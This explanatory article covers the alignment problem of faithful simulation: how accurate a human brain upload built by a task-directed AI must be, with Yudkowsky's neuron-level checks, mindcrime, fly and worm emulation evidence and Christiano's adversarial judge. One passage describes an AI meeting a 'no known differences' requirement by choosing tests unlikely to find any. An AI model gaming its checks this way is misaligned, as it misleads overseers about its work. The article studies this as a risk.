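# Faithful simulation: getting an AI to model humans accurately enough to trust

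## What faithful simulation means and why it was wanted

Faithful simulation is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to get AI systems to do what their makers intend. Someone might one day order a very capable AI to scan a person's brain and then run that person as a computer program. The difficulty is telling the AI how accurate the program has to be. Eliezer Yudkowsky described the problem in *Faithful simulation*, published in April 2016 on Arbital, a wiki-style site for technical explanations. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that began working on alignment in the early 2000s.

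The program is an upload, a running simulation of a particular person made from a scan of their brain. In Yudkowsky's example of what could go wrong, the AI's model of serotonin, a chemical neurons use to signal to each other, has a tiny error that is always in the same direction. The upload might still have the person's voice and childhood memories, but be a psychopath. The AI follows its order without malice, but its users have failed to specify how accurate the simulation must be.

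### The plan behind the problem

The AI that takes the order is a Task AGI, also called a genie. It is an artificial general intelligence that carries out limited jobs for its users, each of which can be finished with a bounded amount of effort. A "Sovereign", by contrast, pursues long-term goals in the world on its own judgement. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* gives several reasons why a genie might be easier to make safe. The genie can ask its users questions before and during a job, its makers can limit its abilities to what the job needs, and explaining one job to it, while hard, might be simpler than explaining everything that people value. The claimed improvement is modest, from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult", and a genie that obeys orders is a constant temptation to whoever gives them.

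The running example in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) is an order to paint every car on Earth pink. The AI has to understand what the users mean by a pink car, and it has to *just* paint the cars, without running people over or covering the planet in paint to make sure it misses none. Yudkowsky split this into problems that researchers might work on separately, including low impact, which means getting a job done with few side effects, and mild optimization, which means stopping once the job is done well enough. Arbital lists faithful simulation alongside these as a subtopic of Task AGI. It fits there awkwardly because nobody can check that an upload is sane just by looking, as a user can check that a car is pink.

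Uploads mattered to people who thought time was short. They expected AGI within decades, expected it to be dangerous by default, and wanted a pivotal act, meaning an action that decisively changes humanity's long-term prospects. Arbital's *Pivotal act* requires a large positive difference "a billion years later". Curing cancer doesn't qualify, because it would leave the danger from AI unchanged. Uploading researchers was one of the candidates that did.

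In Arbital's version of the plan, the users have a genie that is not allowed to model human minds in much detail but can build molecular nanotechnology, or molecule-scale machinery. They order a machine that will scan people's brains and simulate them very fast, "with minimum simulation error". The genie works out how to do this without simulating whole brains as test cases. The users then upload fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed, which gives each researcher about 27 years of working time per day.

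The fifty uploaded people would still have to solve the alignment problem, and they might fail. But uploading would give them practically unlimited time to check their work, when otherwise they would be racing at equal speed against everyone else building AGI. Arbital's argument also relies on scarcity, since these would be the only uploads in the world, whereas a breakthrough in mathematics is one contribution among many. Arbital judged that decades or centuries of unhurried research could plausibly make the difference between a future that achieves nearly all of its possible value and one that achieves nearly none.

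The upload plan had risks that even perfect copying would not remove. Among possible existential catastrophes, Arbital lists a brain scan so detailed that it reveals the algorithms of the cortex and cerebellum, which someone then quickly uses to build a brain-like AI without human values. The plan needs similar scans. The forum thread *Oh, melting the GPUs would not actually be a pivotal act* raises another concern. The "standard counterargument" there is that an AI able to run human minds at high speed already exceeds human ability, so the danger arrives before the uploads can help. One reply is that a limited AI could design the factory for the ultra-fast computers, though getting a limited AI to do neuroscience well may be harder. That seems right, and it points to a difficulty in the plan, which needs a limited AI that is an expert on brains but knows rather little about minds.

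MIRI has since moved away from this approach. MIRI (2017) thought task-directed AGI was the most likely source of a technology that could end the period of acute risk. By the time of MIRI (2024), it had lost most of its hope that alignment research would succeed in time and was seeking an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares still favoured uploading, but they wanted people to enhance themselves first and then, once smarter, work on alignment. Under that plan there might be no genie to instruct, but whoever built the uploads would still need to know when a copy was good enough.

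### Adequate simulation

Yudkowsky states the problem in terms of a physical process $D$ rather than a brain. If $D$ ran for long enough in some specified environment, it would produce trustworthy information of great value. The task is to compute a simulation $S_D$ faster than $D$ could have run. In the upload plan, $D$ is a group of researchers working for decades in reasonable conditions, and the information is whatever they learn about alignment.

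The simulation is *adequate* if the users could put it in the place of $D$, for whatever they wanted $D$ for, and lose almost nothing. Writing $V$ for the expected value that the users get, by their own values, the condition is

$$V(D) - V(S_D) < \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ (epsilon) is a small loss that they are prepared to accept.

An invented example gives a feel for how demanding this is. Say that a sound upload is worth 100, as much as the real person's work would have been, and that a psychopathic upload is worth −1,000, because its users will trust it and it will do harm. Set $\epsilon$ at 1. Now suppose that the uploading procedure has a 2% chance of producing the psychopath:

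- The expected value of using the upload is 0.98 × 100 + 0.02 × (−1,000) = 78.
- The loss against the real person is 100 − 78 = 22, far above 1, so the simulation is inadequate.
- In general, a chance $p$ of the bad upload costs 1,100$p$. Keeping the cost below 1 means keeping $p$ below 1/1,100, or about 0.09%.

Most of that strictness comes from the harm a bad upload does. If a failed upload were useless, worth 0, the same $\epsilon$ would allow a failure rate of just under 1%. Uploading fifty researchers instead of one does not help much, because a skew in how the AGI models serotonin is a fault in the procedure and would affect all of them. There might then be no sound majority to notice the problem. The uploads' speed makes this worse, since they would experience 27 years in the time it takes a user to become suspicious after a day.

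The condition is lenient in other ways. An upload passes even if it is certain to be slightly slower at algebra, which loses it half a point, or if it no longer likes coffee.

The definition also measures the copy only against $D$. If the living researchers would have talked themselves into a mistake, an adequate simulation of them may make the same mistake, and the definition doesn't count this as a failure. One commenter under the announcement from MIRI doubted that people are safe to copy at all: even the nicest human, raised to superintelligence and left running for millions of subjective years, could wipe out everyone else by accident. Another suggested uploading many minds and enhancing all of them slowly, so that none gets far ahead. These comments concern whom to copy and what to let the copies do afterwards. Work on faithful simulation assumes that $D$ deserves trust and addresses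 only how to make a copy that deserves the same trust.

### Why not ask for an exact copy?

Yudkowsky rules out the obvious way to avoid these problems, which is to require that the upload do exactly what the person would have done. His reason is that the brain is "almost certainly a chaotic system", meaning that very small differences in its starting state grow until they change the outcome. Every scan has some error and every computer rounds its numbers, so the upload's brain activity would drift away from the original's even if every part of the model were excellent. Before long the two would be thinking about different things, and a researcher and their upload might be trying different proofs.

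This kind of drift is harmless in itself. The researcher's Tuesday would also have gone differently if a few molecules had started out elsewhere, and the researcher would have been just as sane. But because such drift is normal, a mismatch between upload and original is not evidence of a fault. A usable standard has to allow the differences that arise in a healthy brain and reject those like the serotonin skew. Yudkowsky frames this as a question of what kind of different result the simulation may produce.

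Adequacy answers that question in principle, since it permits only differences that do almost no harm by the users' own values. But to apply the standard, the AGI would have to know that losing one's conscience is a disaster and losing one's taste for coffee is not, and likewise for every other way a mind can change. That is a large part of the job of explaining human values to a machine, and avoiding that job was the main reason to want a Task AGI.

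### The hope for something simpler

Yudkowsky proposed looking for a different standard, *faithful* simulation, that an AGI could apply without knowing what people care about. A simulation is faithful if it passes a fairly simple test of accuracy, chosen so that anything that passes is free of the harmful errors. Such a test would rule out the serotonin skew. It would probably also rule out many changes that nobody would have minded, which Yudkowsky accepts. But the test has to let the AGI simulate at some level above individual quarks, because a test that only a particle-by-particle copy could pass would be safe but useless. The upload also has to run fast enough on the available computers to be worth making.

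He took the idea from low impact. Suppose an AI told to fill a cauldron with water builds a self-replicating robot that also floods the surrounding towns. One remedy is to teach the AI that flooding towns is bad, along with everything else that is bad. Another is to have it avoid *large* effects in general, or check them with the users first. This might be much simpler, because "bad impact" depends on the whole of human values, and an AI that avoids big impacts also avoids the big bad ones. Similarly, "faithful" would be a cruder idea than "adequate" that still covers the dangerous cases and is easier to write down.

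The analogy is to a problem that was itself unsolved. Yudkowsky pointed out that an AI told to minimize its impact might freeze everything within reach so that nothing changes, or alter people's brains so they never notice what it did. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who worked on training AI systems from human judgements, doubted that aiming for low impact saves any effort. In the discussion under Arbital's page on Task AGI, he argued that an AI cannot carry out instructions well without good predictions about the people who gave them, and he saw little hope for a rule against harm that does not involve predicting what the user would call harm. Yudkowsky replied that predicting people correctly in all cases is probably far harder than learning to leave things alone, and he thought it more likely than not that a low-impact genie would be much easier to build than a Sovereign. Neither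 had a result that could settle the question. The claim that "faithful" is simpler than "adequate" is likewise a reasonable guess about what will be easy to specify, and it needs a specification to back it up.

Perhaps the AGI could preserve whatever the brain computes and ignore the rest, much as a programmer can move software to a new machine without copying the old machine's wiring. Yudkowsky uses an example to show that this proposal depends on values, even though it sounds free of them. A brain can be seen as computing the parity of its synapse firings, meaning whether their total number is odd or even, just as truly as it can be seen as computing a proof. A single extra firing flips the parity. Since chaos guarantees that an upload's synapses will not fire exactly as the original's would have, the upload will presumably get the parity wrong about half the time, and nobody will care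 about the error.

So an instruction to preserve the brain's function is incomplete until someone says which function, and people choose the proof over the parity because they care about proofs. If the upload reproduced every input and output exactly, it would preserve all the functions and no one would have to choose. Chaos prevents that exact match, so someone has to choose, and the choice depends on the values that the word "faithful" was supposed to keep out.

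Yudkowsky responded by asking the AGI to reproduce function only at the smallest scale, in models of single neurons and synapses. The AGI would then also be able to check its work without creating and deleting test people, a harm he calls mindcrime. Christiano preferred a test in which a capable judge tries to tell the copy from the person by their behaviour. Imitation learning also starts from behaviour, since it trains a model on records of what the person does.

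## Yudkowsky's view: check the neurons, without running test people

The most direct way to check an uploading procedure is to try it. An AGI could build a trial brain, run it for ten seconds, compare it with the original, adjust its model of serotonin and start again. Yudkowsky objected that this could amount to "creating millions of people and killing them ten seconds later".

### Mindcrime

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this kind of harm mindcrime. The term covers any moral harm that an AI does through its internal computation. Arbital describes several ways this could happen. The most important here is that the best predictive model of a person may itself be a person, which is known as the problem of sapient models.

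Yudkowsky's *Nonperson Predicates* compares predicting people to predicting planets. Astronomers calculated, moment by moment, where a simplified Uranus and its neighbours would be, and their predictions became so accurate that the remaining errors in Uranus's orbit led them to Neptune. An AI that predicts people equally well may end up simulating a simplified person in the same way. If a detailed enough model of Yudkowsky were asked whether it is conscious, it would answer yes, for much the same reason he would. This matters if the model is a person at all, even if it is not the same person as Yudkowsky.

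Arbital accepts that an efficient AI might reason with probabilities and never consider any exact individual. But a model that is abstract in some places could still compute the rest in enough detail to be conscious, and nobody knows how much detail that takes. There could also be more victims than living people, since an AI might consider many hypotheses about each person and discard the ones that fail.

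Abstraction helps little in checking uploads, because the trial brains are supposed to be as much like people as possible. The closer the AGI gets to a correct procedure, the more certain it is that its test cases are people.

### Nonperson predicates

One remedy is to have the AGI screen every program with a nonperson predicate before running it. This is a test that answers either "definitely not a person" or "don't know", and never gives the first answer about a person. It may answer "don't know" about programs that aren't people. Yudkowsky hoped for a collection of these tests, with a quick one to clear most of the AI's models and more specialised ones for its models of people.

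A test that always answers "don't know" meets the definition and is useless. The difficulty is to find one that clears programs complicated enough to be worth running, such as an acceptable model of human behaviour. Arbital gives three reasons to expect this to be very hard:

- Clearing a program requires solid knowledge of something that every conscious process must have, so that its absence proves the program isn't conscious. That is less than a full theory of consciousness, but it may not be much less.
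- No one can approve a whole class of programs if the class is flexible enough to perform any computation. Even a simulation of gravity could, with enough bodies in the right arrangement, encode a computer that encodes a person.
- If the AI's makers forbid the most direct ways of modelling people, the AI will look for the next best way, and the next best way to model a person is unusually likely to be conscious too.

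Bogdan Butnaru pointed out a further problem in a comment on the Arbital page. Running the test $S$ on a program $\pi$ is itself a computation, $S(\pi)$, and a sophisticated analysis of $\pi$ might create a person even if $\pi$ contains none. So one should check that $S(\pi)$ is safe before running it, but using $S$ for that check means running $S(S(\pi))$, which also needs checking, and so on. A test simple enough for its designers to verify by hand would stop the regress, but it would probably return "don't know" for anything as complicated as brain tissue.

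A reader asked Yudkowsky why the AI couldn't work out for itself what a person is. The reply in the discussion was that the AI would have to understand consciousness "without ever simulating anything conscious". Arbital calls this a development-order issue. The natural way to ask is to have the AI predict what people would conclude if they had a thousand years to think about personhood. That request is very likely to fill the AI with detailed models of people thinking, so the users would need to know what a person is before they could safely make it.

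### The finished upload is also a person

Avoiding mindcrime during testing does not protect the final upload. If the procedure works, that upload is a person. The users created this person to do a job, run them at enormous speed, and can switch them off.

*AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) examines this through an imaginary emulation called Emma. A company builds her from the averaged brain scans of thousands of volunteers and gets her to work by trial and error. She goes through the equivalent of several million years of brain activity before her thinking resembles dreaming or psychosis, and about another million before it is coherent. The company then tests her loyalty with staged escapes and bereavements, erases her memory when she fails, and rents her out. Bradley and Saad count ten wrongs: creation, destruction, suffering, deception, brainwashing, surveillance,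 exploitation, confinement, stunting and disenfranchisement.

Emma's early history is close to the testing that Yudkowsky wanted to rule out. Bradley and Saad point out that many of the deleted Emmas were too confused to threaten anyone, so the company couldn't justify deleting them as self-defence. Giving the final Emma a pleasant life wouldn't make up for the deletions either, because a benefit to one person doesn't repair a wrong to another.

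The uploaded researchers would be better off than Emma in that each would remember volunteering. That may partly answer the charge of wrongful creation, and perhaps that of exploitation. But users who aren't sure that an upload is sane have good reasons to confine it, watch it and deceive it in tests. A better test of accuracy would weaken those reasons without removing them, because even a perfect copy of a trustworthy person could change over decades of subjective time. Bradley and Saad think developers should delay building such minds until they can meet these objections, though they don't claim that ethical treatment is impossible.

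### Checking only the small parts

Yudkowsky's proposal does not require a general test of personhood. The AGI would check its simulation of single neurons, then of the synapses between them, and then of larger pieces of tissue, up to about two interacting cortical columns. A column is a narrow vertical block of densely connected neurons in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. If the simulated pieces behaved like the real ones within some tolerance, the AGI would combine them to simulate the whole brain and infer that the whole simulation is faithful too.

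The plan still relies on one judgement about personhood, that two columns are too little to be a person. That is much easier to accept than a rule that has to classify every possible program as a person or not. The proposal also limits what the AGI must know about minds. The AGI has to simplify something to make the upload run faster, and a "functional" model of a neuron might be enough for it to work out what it can leave out, without deciding which of the brain's larger functions people value.

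This approach assumes that accurate parts add up to an accurate whole, and Yudkowsky himself raised the main objection to that assumption. Suppose the AGI may disturb each simulated neuron by only one phonon, the smallest unit of vibration in a material. Each disturbance would be well within the random jostling of heat, but their combined effect could be large if they all push the same way relative to some larger function of the brain. The same could happen if every synapse released slightly too much serotonin, whereas random errors would make some release too much and others too little.

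Some arithmetic shows how much the direction matters. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Let each simulated neuron be off by an amount $e$, and add up the errors:

- If the signs are random and independent, most of the errors cancel. The typical total is $\sqrt{86{,}000{,}000{,}000} \times e$, or about 293,000$e$.
- If the signs are all the same, nothing cancels, and the total is 86 billion $e$.

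The second total is about 293,000 times the first, yet both brains satisfy a rule that no neuron may be off by more than $e$. A stricter rule would help, but it would be demanding. To keep the worst aligned total as small as the typical random one, the AGI would have to divide $e$ by the same 293,000.

This ratio measures how much a per-neuron test can miss, but it doesn't predict how ill the upload would be. If $e$ is a millionth of a neuron's normal output, even the aligned errors change the brain's total output by only a millionth. Neurons in healthy brains also change together, for instance between sleep and waking, and these shared changes are far larger than independent noise would produce. The danger is greatest where the brain amplifies a small, steady error through feedback or learning.

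### Testing for average bias

An obvious fix is to test the average error as well as the individual ones, which works well for the serotonin skew. In a sample of 100 neurons, random errors of size $e$ would average out to about $e/10$, while fully aligned errors would still average $e$. The AGI could take neurons from all over the brain and test them one at a time, without creating a person.

Detecting a bias ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many neurons. With a sample of 10,000, an average bias of $e$/100 would be hard to distinguish from random error. Over the whole brain, that bias adds up to 860 million $e$, about 2,900 times the typical total from random errors. Given enough time, an AGI could reduce the undetected bias further by checking more neurons.

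A worse problem is that errors can average zero and still be correlated with something important. If the simulation makes every neuron that restrains aggression slightly too weak, and an equal number of unrelated neurons slightly too strong, the average error is zero but the upload is more violent. To catch this, the AGI would have to test for bias in the neurons that restrain aggression, so it would have to know which neurons those are and that they matter. There are far more such groups of neurons than anyone could test, and choosing the important ones again depends on human values.

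A compromise is to test for bias within every physical category, such as each cell type, brain region and kind of receptor. The AGI can list these categories from biology alone. The test would catch many realistic faults, because a mistake in modelling one kind of receptor affects the cells that have it rather than an arbitrary set. This would be a substantial improvement on a per-neuron tolerance, though it could still miss patterns that nobody thought to list.

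In a discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky raised two other worries. The first was that if a limited AI isn't allowed to compare thousands of simulated people with thousands of real brains, its column-level tests might miss small differences that add up to an 80% chance of schizophrenia. Doctors diagnose schizophrenia from what a person believes, perceives and does, none of which can be observed by comparing two columns of cortex. To test for it at that scale, researchers would need to know what the early signs look like in the tissue.

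The second concern was that an instruction to leave "no differences you know about" could reward ignorance. An AI that must report zero known differences can succeed by looking hard and finding none, or by choosing tests that were never likely to find any, and the two reports look the same from the outside. Even so, Yudkowsky thought it "very possible" that the simulated human would be faithful if a reasonably smart examiner could find no expected differences in the behaviour of columns.

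### Evidence from worms

Neuroscientists have been trying to build whole nervous systems out of modelled parts, so there is some evidence on whether the inference works. The broadest review, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), uses the word "emulation" only for a model that reproduces a brain's outputs by reproducing its internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. A model can meet this definition without being faithful, because faithfulness depends on how closely its predictions match the animal. The field has no standard way to measure faithfulness and has not settled which biological details a faithful emulation needs.

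The longest-running case is *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with roughly 300 neurons. Researchers published its wiring diagram, or connectome, in 1986. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested whether the wiring predicts how signals travel through the worm. They used light to activate individual neurons in the worm's head and recorded how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals differed from what models based on anatomy predicted. Experiments with mutant worms showed that part of the difference came from signalling outside the synapses, which a wiring diagram leaves out.

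Much of that signalling uses neuropeptides, small molecules that one neuron releases and others can detect without a direct connection. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* is a draft map of this "wireless" network, which is dense and highly interconnected. Models that use recordings of the worm's activity have since made progress. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* compares simulated responses with measured ones by stimulating model neurons one at a time, much as Randi and colleagues did with real neurons.

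The worm models left out some of the parts, so they don't refute the idea that accurate parts make an accurate whole. But they do show that a parts list can easily look complete when it isn't. This also suggests a weakness in stopping at two columns. Serotonin in the human cortex comes mostly from cells deep in the brainstem, whose fibres spread widely. A two-column sample would include the ends of those fibres but not the cells that control them, so it could miss a fault in the serotonin system, which Yudkowsky used as his example.

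### Evidence from flies

Results from fruit flies are more encouraging. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built a model of the adult fly brain with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections. The model neurons are very crude and all follow the same template: each adds up its inputs, gradually leaks charge and fires when it reaches a threshold. The model still recovered parts of the circuits for feeding and grooming. Shuffling the connection strengths changed the activity considerably, so the activity depended on the measured wiring.

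This success is hard to count as support for the local criterion, because the simulation got feeding and grooming right with individual neurons that would fail almost any test of accuracy. Perhaps those behaviors can be reproduced even with inaccurate neurons, in which case getting them right is weak evidence about the rest of the fly.

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company where Shiu now heads engineering, connected this model to a simulated body. The virtual fly walked to food, stopped to clean dust off its antennae and ate. According to Carboncopies, a nonprofit that promotes brain emulation, Eon's chief executive seemed to confirm that the company had uploaded a fly. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* asked how the brain could control the body when the model appeared to have no equivalent of a spinal cord.

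Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how the simulated fly moves. A few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from a fly's brain to its body control direction and speed, while separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. The team chose some of the links between brain and body by hand. The visual input was "decorative", with little effect on behaviour, and learning, hormones and internal states like hunger were largely missing. Eon cautioned against treating the result as proof that structure alone can reproduce everything a fly does.

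Other researchers doubted that the fly brain model contributed much to the behavior. Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a fly body and trained a network to translate between them. The worm model could make the fly walk, as The Transmitter reported in *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, thought any random network connected this way might do the same. Shiu partly agreed, and called Eon's model "not a full blown copy of a fly". More demonstrations followed the release of a male fly's connectome later in the year, including one in which a fly played the video game *Beat Saber*. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found that most of the demonstrations with available source code lacked a full loop from sensation to movement.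 The game-playing fly had learned one track and could not play others.

Eon's demonstration lacked the control that Shiu and colleagues had run on the brain model alone, in which they scrambled the wiring and checked whether the behaviour survived. Without it, a lifelike fly is poor evidence that the parts are right, because the trained controllers can produce lifelike behaviour even when the brain model is wrong.

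### Learning and speed

Most brain models keep their synapses fixed. An emulation like this might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it can't form new memories, and alignment research takes longer than that. A useful upload needs the rules for how synapses change over hours and days, which scientists know much less well than the rules for how neurons fire. These changes are also hard to observe, because the methods that show individual synapses in full detail destroy the tissue.

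The learning rules also seem delicate. Antidepressants alter emotional processing, benzodiazepines impair memory, and lack of sleep disrupts both learning and mood. An upload with slightly wrong learning rules might therefore resemble someone on a long course of a drug, who is recognisably the same person but learns, handles emotion and relates to others differently. As in the aligned-errors problem, the same mistake occurs at every synapse, but here its effects accumulate over time, so a short test of two columns would detect almost none of them.

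The need for speed adds to the pressure to simplify the neurons. A rough estimate from 2026 is that one human emulation running in real time would need 10,000 to 40,000 chips of the H100 class, a type of processor widely used in AI data centres, mostly to hold the state of the synapses in memory. Fifty researchers would need between half a million and two million chips. Adding more chips would speed them up only about fivefold, far short of 10,000 times normal speed, because the chips have to synchronise at every tiny step of the simulation. Yudkowsky's plan assumed far better computers, possibly built with molecular nanotechnology. With anything less, the AGI would have to simplify the simulated neurons heavily, and every simplification uses up some of the tolerance.

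Zanichelli and colleagues recommend using worms, young zebrafish and flies to work out which details matter, since researchers can hope to record activity, wiring and molecules in the same animal. This would also test Yudkowsky's proposal fairly. Researchers could build simulated flies from parts that pass a local test, run each whole fly, and see how often the test had approved a bad one, without creating any human test subjects. (Shiu co-wrote the report, and Zanichelli and colleagues disclose that he holds equity in Eon.) In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research nonprofit in Seattle, estimated that full fly and zebrafish emulations would take three to eight years and a human one a few decades. Anton Arkhipov, a scientist there, also co-wrote the report. Even a good record in flies would not show whether the test can detect schizophrenia or the loss of a conscience, since neither is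 known to occur in flies.

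## Christiano's view: see whether a capable judge can tell copy from person

In a comment on Yudkowsky's page, Paul Christiano suggested that a model of a person is adequate if it is hard to tell from the original by its inputs and outputs alone. How hard that is depends on the judge's ability, so Christiano wanted the judge, or distinguisher, to be as competent as the modeller. The distinguisher tries to tell the simulation's output from the real person's, and the modeller tries to fool it. The copy passes if the distinguisher can do little better than guess.

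Chaos is not a problem for this test, because the copy only has to match how likely a person is to do each thing, not her exact actions. If a researcher would take a certain approach to a proof in 70% of the ways her day could have gone, her upload should take it 70% of the time too.

But her day happens only once, so nobody can observe that 70% directly. The judge has to work out what is normal for her from many different situations, so Christiano thought the key requirement was a judge that can *learn* to detect the relevant differences. He guessed that he would call this "probably easy" for a powerful AI when the difference really matters, and that Yudkowsky would call it far too hard to count on.

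### The adversarial game

Christiano borrowed this idea from machine learning. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) trained two neural networks against each other. One produced images, such as handwritten digits and faces, and the other estimated whether each image was real. The paper compares the networks to counterfeiters and police, who both improve until the fake money can't be told apart from real money.

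For an upload, let $p(x)$ be the probability that the person gives answer $x$, and $q(x)$ the probability that the copy does. The judge reads an answer and reports $D(x)$, its estimate of the chance that the answer came from the person. The two sides then fight over one quantity:

$$\min_q \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}[\log(1 - D(x))]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the person's answers on the left and over the copy's answers on the right. The judge makes the total as large as it can by giving high numbers to the person's answers and low numbers to the copy's. The modeller changes the copy to make the total as small as it can.

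The judge's best strategy follows from a little calculus:

- A single answer $x$ contributes $p \log D + q \log(1 - D)$ to the total.
- The slope of this with respect to $D$ is $p/D - q/(1-D)$.
- The slope is zero, and the contribution largest, when $D = p/(p+q)$.

If the person gives some answer 3% of the time and the copy gives it 1% of the time, the best judge reports a 3/(3+1), or 75%, chance that the answer came from the person. As the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) explains, the judge reports a high number for answers the copy gives too rarely and a low number for those it gives too often, so the reports also show the modeller what to fix. When the copy matches the person exactly, the judge reports 50% for every answer. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that no other copy does as well against the best judge.

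The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity and a judge that finds its best strategy at every step. In real training, however, a generator that trains too long against an outdated judge may produce only a few kinds of output. Early in training, the judge may also reject the generator's output so confidently that the generator learns very little.

### What Yudkowsky and Christiano feared

Yudkowsky (2016) replied that the approach was promising, and that the success of adversarial training in neural networks gave him hope. But he worried that an equally smart adversary might always be able to tell the simulation from the person, especially if the simulation ran fast enough to be useful. The simplifications that make a copy fast may also make it detectable. The judge would then detect a good copy as easily as a psychopathic one, so the test couldn't distinguish between them. He thought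 this was probably repairable, "but perhaps not trivially so".

In his answer on Arbital, Christiano agreed that this was a big problem and called it the more real version of the complaint that perfect simulation is impossible. He made an exception for processes with very small outputs. A copy that only answers yes or no has just one probability to get right for each question, and its answers don't show any vocabulary or sense of humour that could distinguish it from the person. This exception is of limited use for the upload plan, because nobody can explain a solution to alignment in one bit. The uploads could vote on proofs written by other people, but this would give up much of what made them valuable.

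Christiano also raised the converse problem, that even an equally capable judge can't reliably detect some bad simulations.

An invented example shows how a copy could fail in each direction. Suppose the researcher begins half of her answers with "well", and her upload does so 51% of the time but is otherwise perfect. From one answer, the best judge would be right 50.5% of the time, barely better than a coin flip. Now give the judge 10,000 answers from one source and ask which source it was:

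- The researcher would say "well" about 5,000 times and the upload about 5,100 times.
- Chance moves either count by about 50 (one standard deviation).
- A judge that draws the line at 5,050 identifies the upload about 84% of the time.

With 40,000 answers, the judge would be right about 98% of the time. The upload would therefore fail the test because of how often it says "well", even though that difference doesn't matter.

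A second upload has no such habit, but gives a disastrous response to one input in a million. If the judge tries 10,000 random inputs, the chance of missing every bad one is $(1 - 0.000001)^{10{,}000}$, or about 99%. The judge would need about three million tests for a 95% chance of finding one. The fault would appear quickly in use. An upload that lives through 27 years in a day and handles one input per waking minute would receive more than nine million inputs that day and give about nine disastrous responses.

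So the judge would usually reject the harmless upload and almost always pass the dangerous one. A cleverer judge wouldn't help much, because the judge in these calculations already knows exactly what to look for. The test measures how often an upload differs from the person, but whether the upload is adequate depends on how much harm those differences do.

### Looking for trouble on purpose

The judge can test the inputs it suspects instead of sampling at random. Suppose dangerous responses occur on one input in a million, and the judge suspects that they all occur when someone offers the upload a chance to deceive its users. If such offers make up one input in a thousand and the judge is right, one offer in a thousand triggers a dangerous response. Testing 10,000 offers would then have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of missing the fault. The judge could also estimate the overall rate by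 multiplying the failure rate among offers by the share of inputs that are offers. Ten failures in 10,000 offers would give an overall rate of one in a million.

This is a simple case of importance sampling, which means sampling suspicious cases more heavily and then correcting for the imbalance. Researchers already use it on language models. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that some prompts produced a harmful reply only after 10,000 or more samples. The method samples replies from a second model that is more prone to harm, then uses them to estimate the original model's rate of harmful replies. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) adds that any method of searching for bad inputs can yield such an estimate, provided that one can calculate how much more likely each input was to come up in the search than in ordinary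 use. That calculation is feasible for short strings of text but would be very rough for situations in a researcher's life.

Targeted tests would make Christiano's proposal much stronger against faults that somebody can imagine, but would help less with faults that nobody has thought of. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns that results from one search method may not carry over to another, so an upload that passes one search for faults might fail the next. Someone also has to decide to test for deception rather than for "well", which again takes some knowledge of what people care about.

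Christiano suggested that the judge could also ask for intermediate results or simulated measurements of the upload's brain, but he doubted that this evidence would help. It might reveal the serotonin skew, which could show up in a measurement long before it showed up in conversation. But it would also give the judge many more harmless differences to find, which would make Yudkowsky's problem worse.

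### Settling for the closest copy

Christiano himself objected to an obvious repair if every fast copy is detectable, which is to take the copy that the judge finds hardest to detect. In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, a person stacks some blocks in three seconds and succeeds 95% of the time. A robot needs ten seconds to stack them, but it can knock them over just as a person would. The judge can identify the robot at once from a slow success, since the person never stacks that slowly. If the robot instead fails every time, a judge that sees a failure would, by the formula above, put the chance of a human at 0.05/(0.05 + 1), or nearly 5%. The robot is therefore hardest to detect when it always fails, although its users want the slow success.

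Something similar happens with language models. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine models imitate the replies of social media users. In one experiment, each model wrote 20 candidate replies. Picking the candidate that was hardest to detect as AI-written produced replies further in meaning from what the person had written.

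Christiano proposed fixing this by having the person help. In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, a human called Hugh always does the task properly but tries to make the judge mistake him for the machine, while the machine tries to pass for Hugh. In the blocks example, Hugh would slow down to ten seconds. The researcher could likewise drop "well" and write in whatever flat style her upload can manage. That would remove the harmless clue, but the judge would learn nothing about the behaviour she suppresses. This seems a good way to check that a copy can do a job, but a weaker way to check that it is still her.

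### How good does the judge have to be?

Christiano mentioned that Jessica Taylor had discussed the same idea, and later in 2016 she made it part of MIRI's research agenda. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, calls the problem "robust human imitation". A system receives questions in ordinary language and has to answer as a particular person would, and it can learn from a large record of questions the person has already answered. The problem is to train the system with some statistical guarantee that it will eventually give good answers robustly. Taylor and her colleagues wanted a measurable score that rises as the imitation improves and doesn't reward shortcuts like operating on the person's brain to find out what they would have said.

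Their candidate solution was a second system, $B$, that tries to tell $A$'s answers from the person's. But if $B$ understands grammar and not content, $A$ learns only to write grammatical answers. However, a judge doesn't always need all of the person's skills. In an example from Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators*, the person always solves Sudoku puzzles and the imitator can't. The judge catches the imitator by checking the grid, which is much easier than filling it in. Judging alignment research is unlikely to be so easy. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* left open whether the judge must be smarter than the imitator, and by how much.

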